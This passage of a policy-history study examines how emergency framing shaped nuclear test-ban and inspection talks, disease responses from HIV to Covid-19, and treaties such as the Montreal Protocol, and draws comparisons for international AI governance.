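The two sides came closest to agreement on inspections after the missile crisis, in talks that began with a misunderstanding. On October 30, 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. The conversation led Premier Nikita Khrushchev to believe that Washington would settle for two to four inspections. On December 19, Khrushchev wrote to accept inspection in principle and offered two or three, evidently expecting a deal. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Burr and Montford found no American record of the conversation, but the interpreter supported Dean's account.

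Kennedy's letter went some way to meet Soviet fears of spying. It accepted any reasonable precautions on inspectors' travel, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. In private, Kennedy authorized the head of the US arms control agency to settle for five inspections a year. The public positions were seven and three, so the real gap was two, but Khrushchev would not move. In a joint letter of April 15, 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of a quota spread over several years (US State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper story in the Papers Past archive, put the offer at 30 visits over seven years, or a little more than four a year.

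The two sides also disagreed about the order of negotiation. Moscow wanted to fix the quota first and work out the rest afterwards, while the West wanted to know how inspectors would operate before naming a final figure. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many senators thought even the Western terms were too soft. Defense secretary Robert McNamara answered that the country would run greater risks without a treaty, but the administration would not declassify the comparison of arsenals that would have shown an American lead.

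Khrushchev objected that inspectors would be spies. He had reason to worry, given what Eisenhower had wanted from them and the KGB's recent arrest of Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West. In July 1963, when Western negotiators in Moscow offered safeguards against espionage, Khrushchev said this was like a cat promising not to eat mice. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off.

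So the negotiators dropped the question. On July 2, Khrushchev had already proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where no inspection was needed. The three governments finished the text in under two weeks and signed it on August 5. The Joint Chiefs backed it in return for an "aggressive" program of underground tests, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended the main source of fallout from the three signatories but did little to slow their weapons programs. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

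### What the missile crisis changed

Khrushchev linked the crisis to the test ban. In his letter of December 19, he called ending tests "a far simpler question" than the one the two sides had just settled over Cuba. In their new year greeting to Washington, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev and Brezhnev (1962) wrote that people everywhere now expected energetic work on problems that might cause new crises. Burr and Montford also think the danger increased both sides' interest in a treaty.

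The dates make the crisis look less decisive. A chronology by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that Britain and the United States proposed a test ban limited to the atmosphere and the sea in April 1959. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, they proposed one covering everything but underground tests. Khrushchev rejected it and kept rejecting the idea until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. Soviet diplomats had also offered three inspections in July 1960 and later withdrawn them, so the two or three offered in December 1962 were not a breakthrough.

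Earlier crises had only harmed the talks. The negotiators were close to a partial agreement in May 1960 when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have completed it collapsed. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev resumed testing. Within days Kennedy ordered American tests to restart, and he said of the Soviets, "They had spit in our eye three times." Danger alone can't explain why the Cuban crisis was different. One difference is that it ended in a compromise, which gave each leader some evidence that the other would step back from war. In the terms of the trust dilemma, the crisis may have made each side more confident in the other's restraint as well as more afraid of a clash.

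Détente is the obvious alternative explanation. On June 10, 1963, Kennedy gave a speech at American University that called for a calmer view of the Cold War and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and talks in Moscow followed within weeks. Kennedy's approach looks much like Wæver's advice to take issues out of the emergency category. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since Kennedy might never have given that speech if he had not just come close to nuclear war.

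A shared worry about third countries probably mattered as much as either. Kennedy wanted a treaty largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and had the American envoy, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program. Khrushchev didn't respond, but he was quarreling bitterly with Beijing and seems to have welcomed a treaty that would isolate it. Soviet officials also wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. At a reception in Moscow during the talks, Andrei Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let the world call Beijing to account when it tested. China tested in October 1964 anyway, and neither it nor France ever signed. The two rivals agreed in part because each saw another country as a threat, so the 1963 treaty is an awkward example both for the view that rivalry always blocks treaties and for the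 view that concern for humanity produced this one.

Nuclear parity does little to explain the 1963 test ban. The United States had many more weapons, and McNamara favored a ban because it would help preserve that lead, although the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. Each government could find its own advantage in the treaty, which supports Lewis-Jones's claim that states will protect humanity only when they can describe doing so as national security.

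What each side could detect from home best explains the scope of the treaty. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of 1961 almost as soon as it happened. The treaty banned the tests that such instruments could detect and left out the rest. In August 1963 the arms control official Adrian Fisher was already urging the use of satellites to watch for tests in space. Satellites mattered more in 1972, when the first agreements limiting long-range missiles relied on each side's "national technical means" of watching the other and forbade interference with them. Better monitoring did not bring agreement by itself. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, instruments could detect almost any test above one kiloton, but the United States had still not ratified the comprehensive ban it signed in 1996.

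The hotline is better evidence of the crisis's influence. During those two weeks, important messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive, and on June 20, 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. Such a link had been proposed before the crisis, but the crisis gave the leaders a personal reason to want one. The hotline also required very little of them. It involved no weapons restrictions or inspections, so it was a weaker form of cooperation than any arms limit.

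### Inspectors arrive

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought inspection to much of the world by exempting the countries that most needed to trust one another. Five states could keep nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material in civilian plants stays there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the view of Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that this arrangement became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a gain in limiting the spread of weapons. Parity matters in that account, as it did not in 1963, but the account leaves out how much the superpowers already shared an interest in limiting the spread of weapons in 1963.

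Alarm did later improve the safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons program alongside the plants they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the sites a country declares. The danger was specific and proven, and the new powers fixed the fault the discovery had exposed.

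The superpowers opened their own sites to each other only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them, and kept a full-time post outside a missile factory in each country for up to thirteen years. At first, the treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, the number Moscow had refused in 1960.

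Fear had run high for years before this and had not been enough. Huge protests broke out in Western Europe against new American missiles, and when the missiles arrived in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The change came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to cut military spending and was willing to open Soviet society in ways Khrushchev was not. Once Moscow agreed to intrusive inspection, American officials dropped some of their demands, partly because those demands would have given Soviet inspectors the same rights at American defense plants. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

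### From warheads to software

Officials and researchers often cite these events when they discuss AI. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful because the cases differ. For example, they can help explain why a method that worked for warheads might fail for software.

A nuclear weapon does one thing, and banning nuclear tests took almost nothing from civilian life. Even the small civilian use caused trouble in the negotiations. The US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions and wanted the treaty to permit them, but others objected that a weapons test could be disguised as engineering, and the negotiators in Moscow had to leave the idea out. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the systems that worry governments also write software and help doctors, so limiting them would affect much of the economy. Private companies build most of it, whereas governments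 owned and paid for nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI that bear on alarm. Hiroshima gave everyone a vivid picture of the danger before talks began, while the accident risks of AI are subtle and partly theoretical. A nuclear explosion can be detected from across a border, but training a dangerous model produces no such signal. This makes it hard to identify an equivalent of atmospheric testing, an activity governments could ban without on-site inspections. The large data centers that train frontier models are the most likely candidate because outsiders can see the buildings, but they can't tell what the computers inside are doing. AI negotiators might therefore start with a dispute like the one over underground tests, without the easier part of the problem that negotiators could settle in 1963.

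Secrecy modeled on the 1946 Act might do less damage in AI at first, because much of the research is already public and many countries have the skills. But the Act's history also shows how quickly legislators can tighten a bill after one spy scandal and how slowly they loosen the law afterward.

Once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, additional nuclear weapons also add little to its security. This made limits acceptable, because a country could give up a whole class of missiles and remain safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point of diminishing returns for AI. A government that believes each advance could matter will find it hard to judge how much restraint is safe, even after a crisis.

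## The disease record: money, emergency powers and withheld samples

In the nuclear cases, nearly every alarm about a common danger was also an alarm about a rival. Disease outbreaks come closer to showing what emergency framing does when no state is the enemy. Since 2000, governments have described several diseases as security threats, and they have usually found money quickly. They have been less willing to share what other countries needed, such as virus samples and vaccines.

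### HIV at the Security Council

On January 10, 2000, US Vice President Al Gore presided over the UN Security Council's first meeting on a disease. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* quotes him arguing that year that HIV "strikes at the military, and subverts the forces of order and peacekeeping". In July the Council passed Resolution 1308, which warned that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

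The measures were much narrower than the warning. According to *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus* (Feldbaum, 2009), the resolution applied only to UN peacekeepers, and it encouraged but did not require governments to offer them education, testing and treatment. Some governments thought AIDS belonged to the General Assembly, and others feared interference with their armies. Malawi's ambassador pointed out that the countries with the worst epidemics had been stable for a decade or more. The American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, got around these objections by concentrating on the link between AIDS and peacekeepers, which the American side later admitted was "overblown". Holbrooke also wanted African votes for a cut in American dues to the UN.

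International funding for HIV was $300 million to $400 million a year in the late 1990s and rose steeply from 2000. American spending on the global epidemic, including research, went from about $300 million in 1999 to more than $1 billion in 2002 and $2.5 billion in 2005. General growth in aid can't explain these increases, because total development aid rose only 14 percent between 2000 and 2003, from $53.6 billion to $61.1 billion.

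The link between security talk and funding is less clear. The largest commitment was PEPFAR, the $15 billion, five-year program that President George W. Bush announced in January 2003. A White House fellow who helped design it told Feldbaum that national security hardly came up, although a newspaper headline the day after the announcement attributed the program to security concerns. The planners asked whether treatment was affordable and whether it would work in Africa. The price of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 a year per patient to under $300. Of the 15 countries they chose, only Ethiopia and Nigeria were on the intelligence agencies' list of five strategically important countries with growing epidemics. Evangelical Christians had lobbied for the program, and the White House wanted a kinder image before it invaded Iraq.

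Feldbaum still doubts that presidents and prime ministers would have taken up HIV without the security argument. That is plausible but hard to test, because drug prices were falling in the same years. The security argument probably got leaders' attention, and other arguments then persuaded them to spend.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe argued that framing the disease as a security threat attracts money but moves the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. The framing makes help depend on the donor's national interest and lets governments treat soldiers and elites first. Calling the illness an overwhelming threat also undermines efforts to reduce its stigma. Elbe did not think securitization theory could settle whether the benefits outweighed these harms.

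Some of the costs appeared on a small scale. The Pentagon started an HIV program for foreign armies in 2001 with nine African militaries, and by 2005 it was working in 71 countries. It aimed partly to keep African peacekeepers healthy so that Americans would not have to replace them. The program was much smaller than PEPFAR, and it reached soldiers whom civilian programs often missed. The harm to peacekeeping politics was greater. Eritrea asked the UN to keep HIV-positive troops out of its territory, and Sudan demanded "AIDS-free" African Union monitors in Darfur. The UN's adviser on HIV and peacekeeping thought these demands were partly political tactics. Countries that tested their peacekeepers did not share the results with the UN, so nobody could measure the problem the Security Council had warned about.

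Feldbaum found clearer benefits in Uganda and Thailand, whose leaders had treated HIV early on as a threat to their own countries, though not one posed by a foreign state. National security framing doesn't have to involve rivalry between states, although with AI it usually does.

### Indonesia stops sending samples

In 2005 and 2006 governments feared that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread easily between people. Barack Obama, then a new senator, and a colleague warned in a newspaper article that a pandemic could threaten governments around the world, and a British government office called bird flu as serious a threat as terrorism. Elbe (2010), in *Haggling over viruses*, credits the alarm with leading more than 140 countries to write pandemic plans and donors to pledge $2.7 billion, of which they paid out $1.5 billion. The plans helped governments feel readier for the swine flu pandemic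 of 2009.

The alarm also disrupted a routine that had worked for half a century. Countries sent influenza samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), which tracked the virus and supplied strains for vaccines. Then rich countries with no human cases of H5N1 began stockpiling the antiviral drug Tamiflu. Indonesia had cases but could not buy any Tamiflu until Australia and Thailand shared theirs. In 2006 the Indonesian health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned from a journalist that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. That December, Indonesia, which had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, stopped sending samples.

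Elbe argues that the emergency response caused this in two ways. The scramble for drugs showed poorer countries that they would be last in line, and the fear made Indonesia's viruses valuable. The minister, Supari, reacted with "bargaining power!" on learning that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others and so the best basis for a vaccine.

The vaccine shortage was real. A 2009 estimate put likely world output in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic at 2.5 billion doses. Indonesia's 240 million people would have needed 480 million of them, at two doses each, or almost a fifth of the total.

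Nothing clearly obliged Indonesia to share its virus samples. Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that the sharing network was not based on a treaty, and that new international health rules required governments to send WHO "public health information" but did not mention samples. The United States argued that the rules covered samples anyway. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their own biological resources. Fidler thinks this was a poor fit, because that treaty exists to conserve useful species, while governments want to eradicate bird flu.

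Offers of money and vaccine did not end the dispute. In February 2007 Supari turned down a WHO offer of a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed, because Indonesia wanted a right to the benefits, not charity. In March the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying disagreement continued. Some Western governments feared what *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* calls "viral blackmail". Supari in turn treated the virus as a security matter, accusing the United States of diverting samples to weapons research and wanting an American naval laboratory out of the country.

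In May 2011, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework at the World Health Assembly. Countries agreed to share samples promptly, and companies that receive them sign contracts to provide benefits in return, such as a tenth of their pandemic vaccine, free or at an affordable price. Manufacturers also pay half of the network's running costs. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher interviewed in *One world, one health*, thought Indonesia's refusal had done some good by forcing people to consider fairness. In the same interview, the virologist Malik Peiris called the framework a start that covers only influenza. It is a modest start, since a tenth of 2.5 billion doses would protect about 125 million people, roughly half of Indonesia's population.

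The $2.7 billion might have come from ordinary health budgets if ministers had acted on scientific advice. The 2011 framework seems less likely to have happened without the alarm, which gave a poor country leverage over rich ones. But Elbe cautions that Indonesian domestic politics also played a part. The world also went years without reliable samples from the country where a pandemic seemed most likely to start.

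### A vaccination drive as cover

*Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* points out that "health security" can mean protecting people from disease, protecting trade or fighting terrorism. These aims can conflict. In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad. The agency hoped to collect DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. American forces killed bin Laden there in May, and newspapers revealed the ruse in July.

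Health workers who had nothing to do with the operation suffered for it. In 2012 Pakistan ordered the foreign staff of the charity Save the Children to leave, though the charity denied any part in the scheme. That June, militant commanders in the tribal region of Waziristan banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped. In December, gunmen killed nine vaccination workers in a few days. Pakistan recorded 58 polio cases in 2012 and 306 in 2014.

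The CIA did not cause all of this, since militants had opposed vaccination before 2011 and fighting kept health workers out of some districts. Better evidence of the CIA's effect comes from the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, who compared children born before and after the revelation and found that vaccination fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The Taliban's use of the story probably carried more weight there. The White House said in 2014 that the CIA had stopped using vaccination programs as cover, but by then parents could point to a real case.

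Weapons inspectors have had the same problem. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. That year the UN replaced the inspecting body with one staffed by UN employees instead of people on loan from governments. Khrushchev had objected in 1963 that inspectors would be spies, and the Iraqi case gave later governments a real example, which they could also cite if invited to open their data centers.

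### Ebola: troops and closed borders

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa began to draw international attention in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control. WHO declared an international emergency in August. On September 18 the Security Council passed Resolution 2177, which more than 130 countries co-sponsored. *Dimensions of Health Security* lists it as the third of the Council's health resolutions, after 1308 and a second one on HIV in 2011. The Council called the outbreak a "threat to international peace and security", stronger language than it had used on HIV, and asked governments to send help and to lift travel and border restrictions.

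Help came quickly, and some of it was announced before the Council voted. Two days before the resolution passed, President Obama committed up to 3,000 troops to Liberia, and he too described Ebola as a possible threat to global security. The day after the vote, the General Assembly backed the UN's first emergency health mission. Britain sent soldiers to Sierra Leone, and in December Congress approved $5.4 billion. The alarm in Washington mattered more than the Council's vote. Médecins Sans Frontières, which normally keeps its distance from armies, had already asked for military units trained to handle biological hazards, because no civilian organization had enough people who could do the work.

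The help came too late. American troops built 11 treatment centers in Liberia, but *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the centers had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients and that nine of them had never had one. Infections had already fallen, partly because Liberians had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. A faster response in spring 2014 would have depended more on a better-funded WHO than on a Security Council resolution.

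Governments also used emergency measures against the people at risk. In August 2014 Liberian soldiers sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, and fired on residents who tried to leave. A teenage boy died, and the government lifted the cordon after ten days. In October, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, against the Council's request. The fear that led them to close their borders also led other governments to send troops.

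### Covid-19: a shared danger and a suspected culprit

In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war, and Donald Trump called himself a wartime president. That May the American health and defense departments began Operation Warp Speed with about $10 billion, and regulators authorized the first vaccine in December. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers first in line for supplies. But war talk was not necessary for every success. Germany's president said in April that the pandemic was not a war, and Germany later gave up to €375 million to BioNTech, which developed the first authorized vaccine.

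Governments were much slower to share supplies. By late April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with bans or limits on exports, mostly of medical supplies. Germany had blocked mask exports even to its European neighbors. In 2021 India held back vaccine exports as its own cases surged, although COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, depended on an Indian factory. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year and delivered fewer than half. Governments faced the same virus, but each answered first to its own citizens, as one would expect from Wæver's argument about who speaks for humanity.

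The most useful sharing came before governments declared an emergency. On January 11, 2020, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, which let companies start designing vaccines. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

The argument over the virus's origin then made the pandemic a dispute between rival governments. The United States and China disagreed for more than three months over whether a Security Council resolution on Covid should mention WHO, and the Council did not pass it until July 1, 2020. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. A WHO-led team visited Wuhan early in 2021 and had trouble getting raw data. In May President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate, and in July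 China rejected a WHO plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. WHO's advisers reported in June 2025 that China had still not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory records they had asked for.

Chinese secrecy was only partly a reaction to these accusations. Officials had also concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, when nobody was blaming a laboratory, and before foreign governments were paying attention to Wuhan, they had reprimanded doctors there for sharing warnings. But the accusations made openness riskier for Beijing, because any record it released might be used as evidence against it. Of the disease cases, this example of the transparency–security trade-off is the closest to AI.

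### A binding agreement that nobody can sign

In March 2021, 25 heads of government joined WHO's director in calling for a pandemic treaty, which they compared to the institutions that countries built after the Second World War. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

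The Pandemic Agreement's central bargain is a wider version of the 2011 influenza framework. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating companies would aim to give WHO access to a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes that negotiators left the details to an annex, and that governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

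Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. The Assembly extended the talks by a year, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. Developing countries wanted companies to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its sequence. September's talks ended without consensus on which pathogens the system should cover or how laboratories and sequence databases would take part, although Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that delegates found the mood calm and saw no reason to rush. On November 13 governments reaffirmed that they would finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

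The alarm of 2020 was probably necessary for the agreement, since governments had felt no urgency about a general pandemic treaty before. But it has not settled the question Indonesia raised in 2006. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* traces that question through the influenza framework to the present talks. Governments that watched richer countries buy up vaccines in 2021 have good reason to want contracts before they hand anything over.

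### How far the pattern extends

In these episodes, emergency framing brought money within months, but it also made countries less willing to share with one another, because alarm made each country's samples, drugs or data more valuable to keep. Some of the money would probably have come without security talk, and some cooperation certainly did. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to a WHO campaign led by an American doctor and partly funded by the United States. The campaign eradicated the disease by 1980, mostly as routine public health work.

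Governments can also treat a disease as something between routine and an emergency. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler examine risk as an alternative frame for global health that draws attention to the social conditions that make people vulnerable. Wenham (2019) proposes distinguishing health emergencies, threats, risks and concerns, so that governments do not treat every disease alike. Neither scheme would have produced vaccines for Indonesia, but governments might have stockpiled less if they had been less frightened.

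The comparison between disease and AI is limited mainly because states don't gain power over their rivals by building pathogens, apart from the weapons that the Biological Weapons Convention bans. A government that reports an outbreak honestly may lose trade and tourists, but its military position hardly changes. AI could give power to whoever builds it, so a government that shares AI safety findings may worry about helping a competitor as well as about getting nothing in return. Alarm may therefore damage reciprocity between the United States and China more than the disease record suggests.

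Cooperation on AI may also be easier in one respect, because any single government has less to gain by holding out. Indonesia had leverage because the West needed viruses that were circulating there, but AI researchers in one country can often rediscover what those in another have withheld.

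## Comparing treaties made with and without emergency framing

The nuclear and disease records each follow one danger over decades. Comparing several dangers more strictly tests the claim that governments accept binding limits on a dangerous technology only when they see an emergency. Nathan Sears, then at the University of Toronto, made the most ambitious such comparison in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023).

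### Sears's ten dangers

The dissertation covers ten campaigns, beginning in the 1940s, to make states treat something as a threat to all humanity. Sears counted a campaign as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue described a threat to human survival and offered a way out, but states did not do enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". The six that failed by this standard concerned international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. The four that succeeded at least in part concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the planet).

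In Sears's explanation, the great powers decide between them what happens because no world body has the authority or means to act for humanity. In each case, a story about saving humanity competes with one about saving the nation. The stability of the distribution of power among states, the influence at home of the people telling each story, and leaders' beliefs about the threat all affect which story prevails. Where the national story prevails, governments fear one another more than they fear the common danger, and the campaign fails. The atomic talks of 1946 fit this explanation because the balance of power was shifting, General Groves had more influence than the scientists, and few leaders feared an arms race.

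Sears examined three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The AI case doesn't cover the extinction statement or the diplomacy that followed it, because Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to a tribute by Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March.

Another tribute, *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), raises two objections. The first is that it is odd to call the ban on biological weapons a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The second is that the limits on anti-ballistic missiles were an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

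The explanation is also close to circular. Great powers that agree a danger requires extraordinary action are already cooperating to a large degree, so it is not surprising that agreement goes with success. Testing the explanation requires judging relations between the great powers on separate evidence, such as wars, crises and summits.

### Time and timing

Uchaev and Kvartalnov judge past attempts at macrosecuritization more harshly than Sears does. They hold that none has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change, and they criticize scholars for neglecting these failures or explaining them one at a time. They find that in the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, as in the atomic talks of the 1940s, states assumed an endless future and learned to live with the threat. In an earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) described the dilemma this creates for nuclear weapons. If people accept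 that time may run out, they are drawn towards a hierarchy above states, but if they don't, they underestimate the danger of nuclear war and make it more likely.

Events around 1990 help distinguish the two theories. Relations between Washington and Moscow were better than at any time since 1945, yet the climate talks ended in 1992 with no fixed limits on emissions, which is a problem for Sears if good relations are supposed to be enough. But in 1990 many of the same governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals that destroy ozone, which suggests that sovereign states can act against a global danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that few people thought ozone loss would end human history. If so, a warning may work better when officials can imagine ordinary life continuing after the remedy.

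A third explanation is that agreement about the danger came too late. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, argues that people disagreed about whether the atomic bomb was an existential threat when it was new. By the time most of them recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb and it had become hard to give up. An online summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, adds that nuclear deterrence seems to make large wars rarer but passes much of the risk to later generations. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war would probably kill them but did not list it among their country's main problems. They saw it as distant and beyond their control. On this view, a limit is easiest to agree on before anyone relies on the technology, but that is also when warnings about it are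 least convincing.

### Ten agreements side by side

The table below covers ten agreements on cross-border dangers, excluding nuclear arms control treaties. "Strong" framing means that prominent officials or scientists had described the danger as a threat to human survival before the talks ended. "Some" means that such claims were made but other motives did more to drive the talks.

| Agreement | Emergency framing beforehand | Great-power relations | Binding limit? | Verified? |
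|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Little | Short thaw in the Cold War | Yes | Yes, by open inspection |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Some | Easing, despite the Vietnam War | Yes | Only on the Moon |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Some | Détente | Yes | No |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | Disputed | Late Cold War thaw | Yes | Reported data, checked against air samples |
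| UN climate convention (1992) | Strong | Best since 1945 | No fixed limit | Reports only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Some | Good | Yes | Yes, by international inspectors |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Humanitarian, not about survival | Good, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out | Yes, for members | Mostly reports |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate (1997) | Strong | Good, but the United States did not ratify | Yes, for richer members | Yes, experts reviewed emissions data |
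| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Strong | US–China climate deal in 2014 | No, countries choose their targets | Reports and expert review |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Little in the text | Poor, with Russia and China outside the talks | General duties, with defense exempt | Reports only |

The Antarctic Treaty shows that countries can agree to binding limits without emergency framing. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped, but scientists from twelve countries had just worked there together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Their governments agreed to freeze the claims and to ban military bases and nuclear explosions. Each of the twelve could send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, while its negotiators in Geneva were resisting even a limited number of visits to Soviet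 soil. It had little to hide in Antarctica, so it gave up almost nothing by allowing inspections there.

The Outer Space Treaty also required little sacrifice. It forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower had come to depend on. Both treaties fit the lock-in argument better than they fit any explanation based on alarm, because governments gave up options they had not yet used.

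The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows how far AI diplomacy can get without emergency framing. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members joined the negotiations. The convention is legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks of AI systems, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. They report to one another on what they have done, without inspections. Each country chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or use other means. The convention excludes national defense, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their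 national security. It also sets no cap on what anyone may build, so it has the legal form of the fourth rung on the ladder of cooperation but little of the substance.

Campaigners for the landmine ban talked about maimed farmers and children, and won a binding treaty after about a year of formal diplomacy. The three largest military powers stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, so rivalry framing weakened a binding limit that humanitarian framing had helped produce.

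The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most demanding of the ten. The United States and Russia together declared almost 70,000 metric tons of chemical agents and had to destroy all of it, which the United States finished doing in 2023. International inspectors watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, especially the 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, caused horror and fear that such weapons would spread, but few people claimed that humanity's survival was at stake. The end of the Cold War did more to make the treaty possible, because neither army still expected to fight the other with gas in Germany. These cases show that binding and even verified limits don't require shared-threat framing, but not that such limits are easy to reach when a great power still wants what the treaty would ban.

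Strong alarm is also not enough to get the most powerful countries to accept binding limits. In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto warned that the consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war" and called for countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005. After the American government refused fixed targets, the UN climate convention of 1992 asked rich countries to aim to return emissions to their 1990 level but did not oblige them to do so. The Kyoto Protocol then set binding targets for richer countries but no limit for China, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that left out developing countries. The Paris Agreement brought in both the United States and China by letting each country choose its own target. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also followed grave warnings about human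 survival, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Ozone: an emergency or a managed risk?

Ozone is the most hopeful case in the table, so it matters which framing helped it succeed. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required a full phase-out, and every UN member has joined the protocol.

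Sears counts the Montreal Protocol as a successful macrosecuritization, and some evidence supports that reading. Satellite pictures of the ozone hole frightened people, the danger was global, and governments agreed to cuts before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The Protocol also bars members from buying CFCs from non-members, an unusually tough measure for an environmental treaty.

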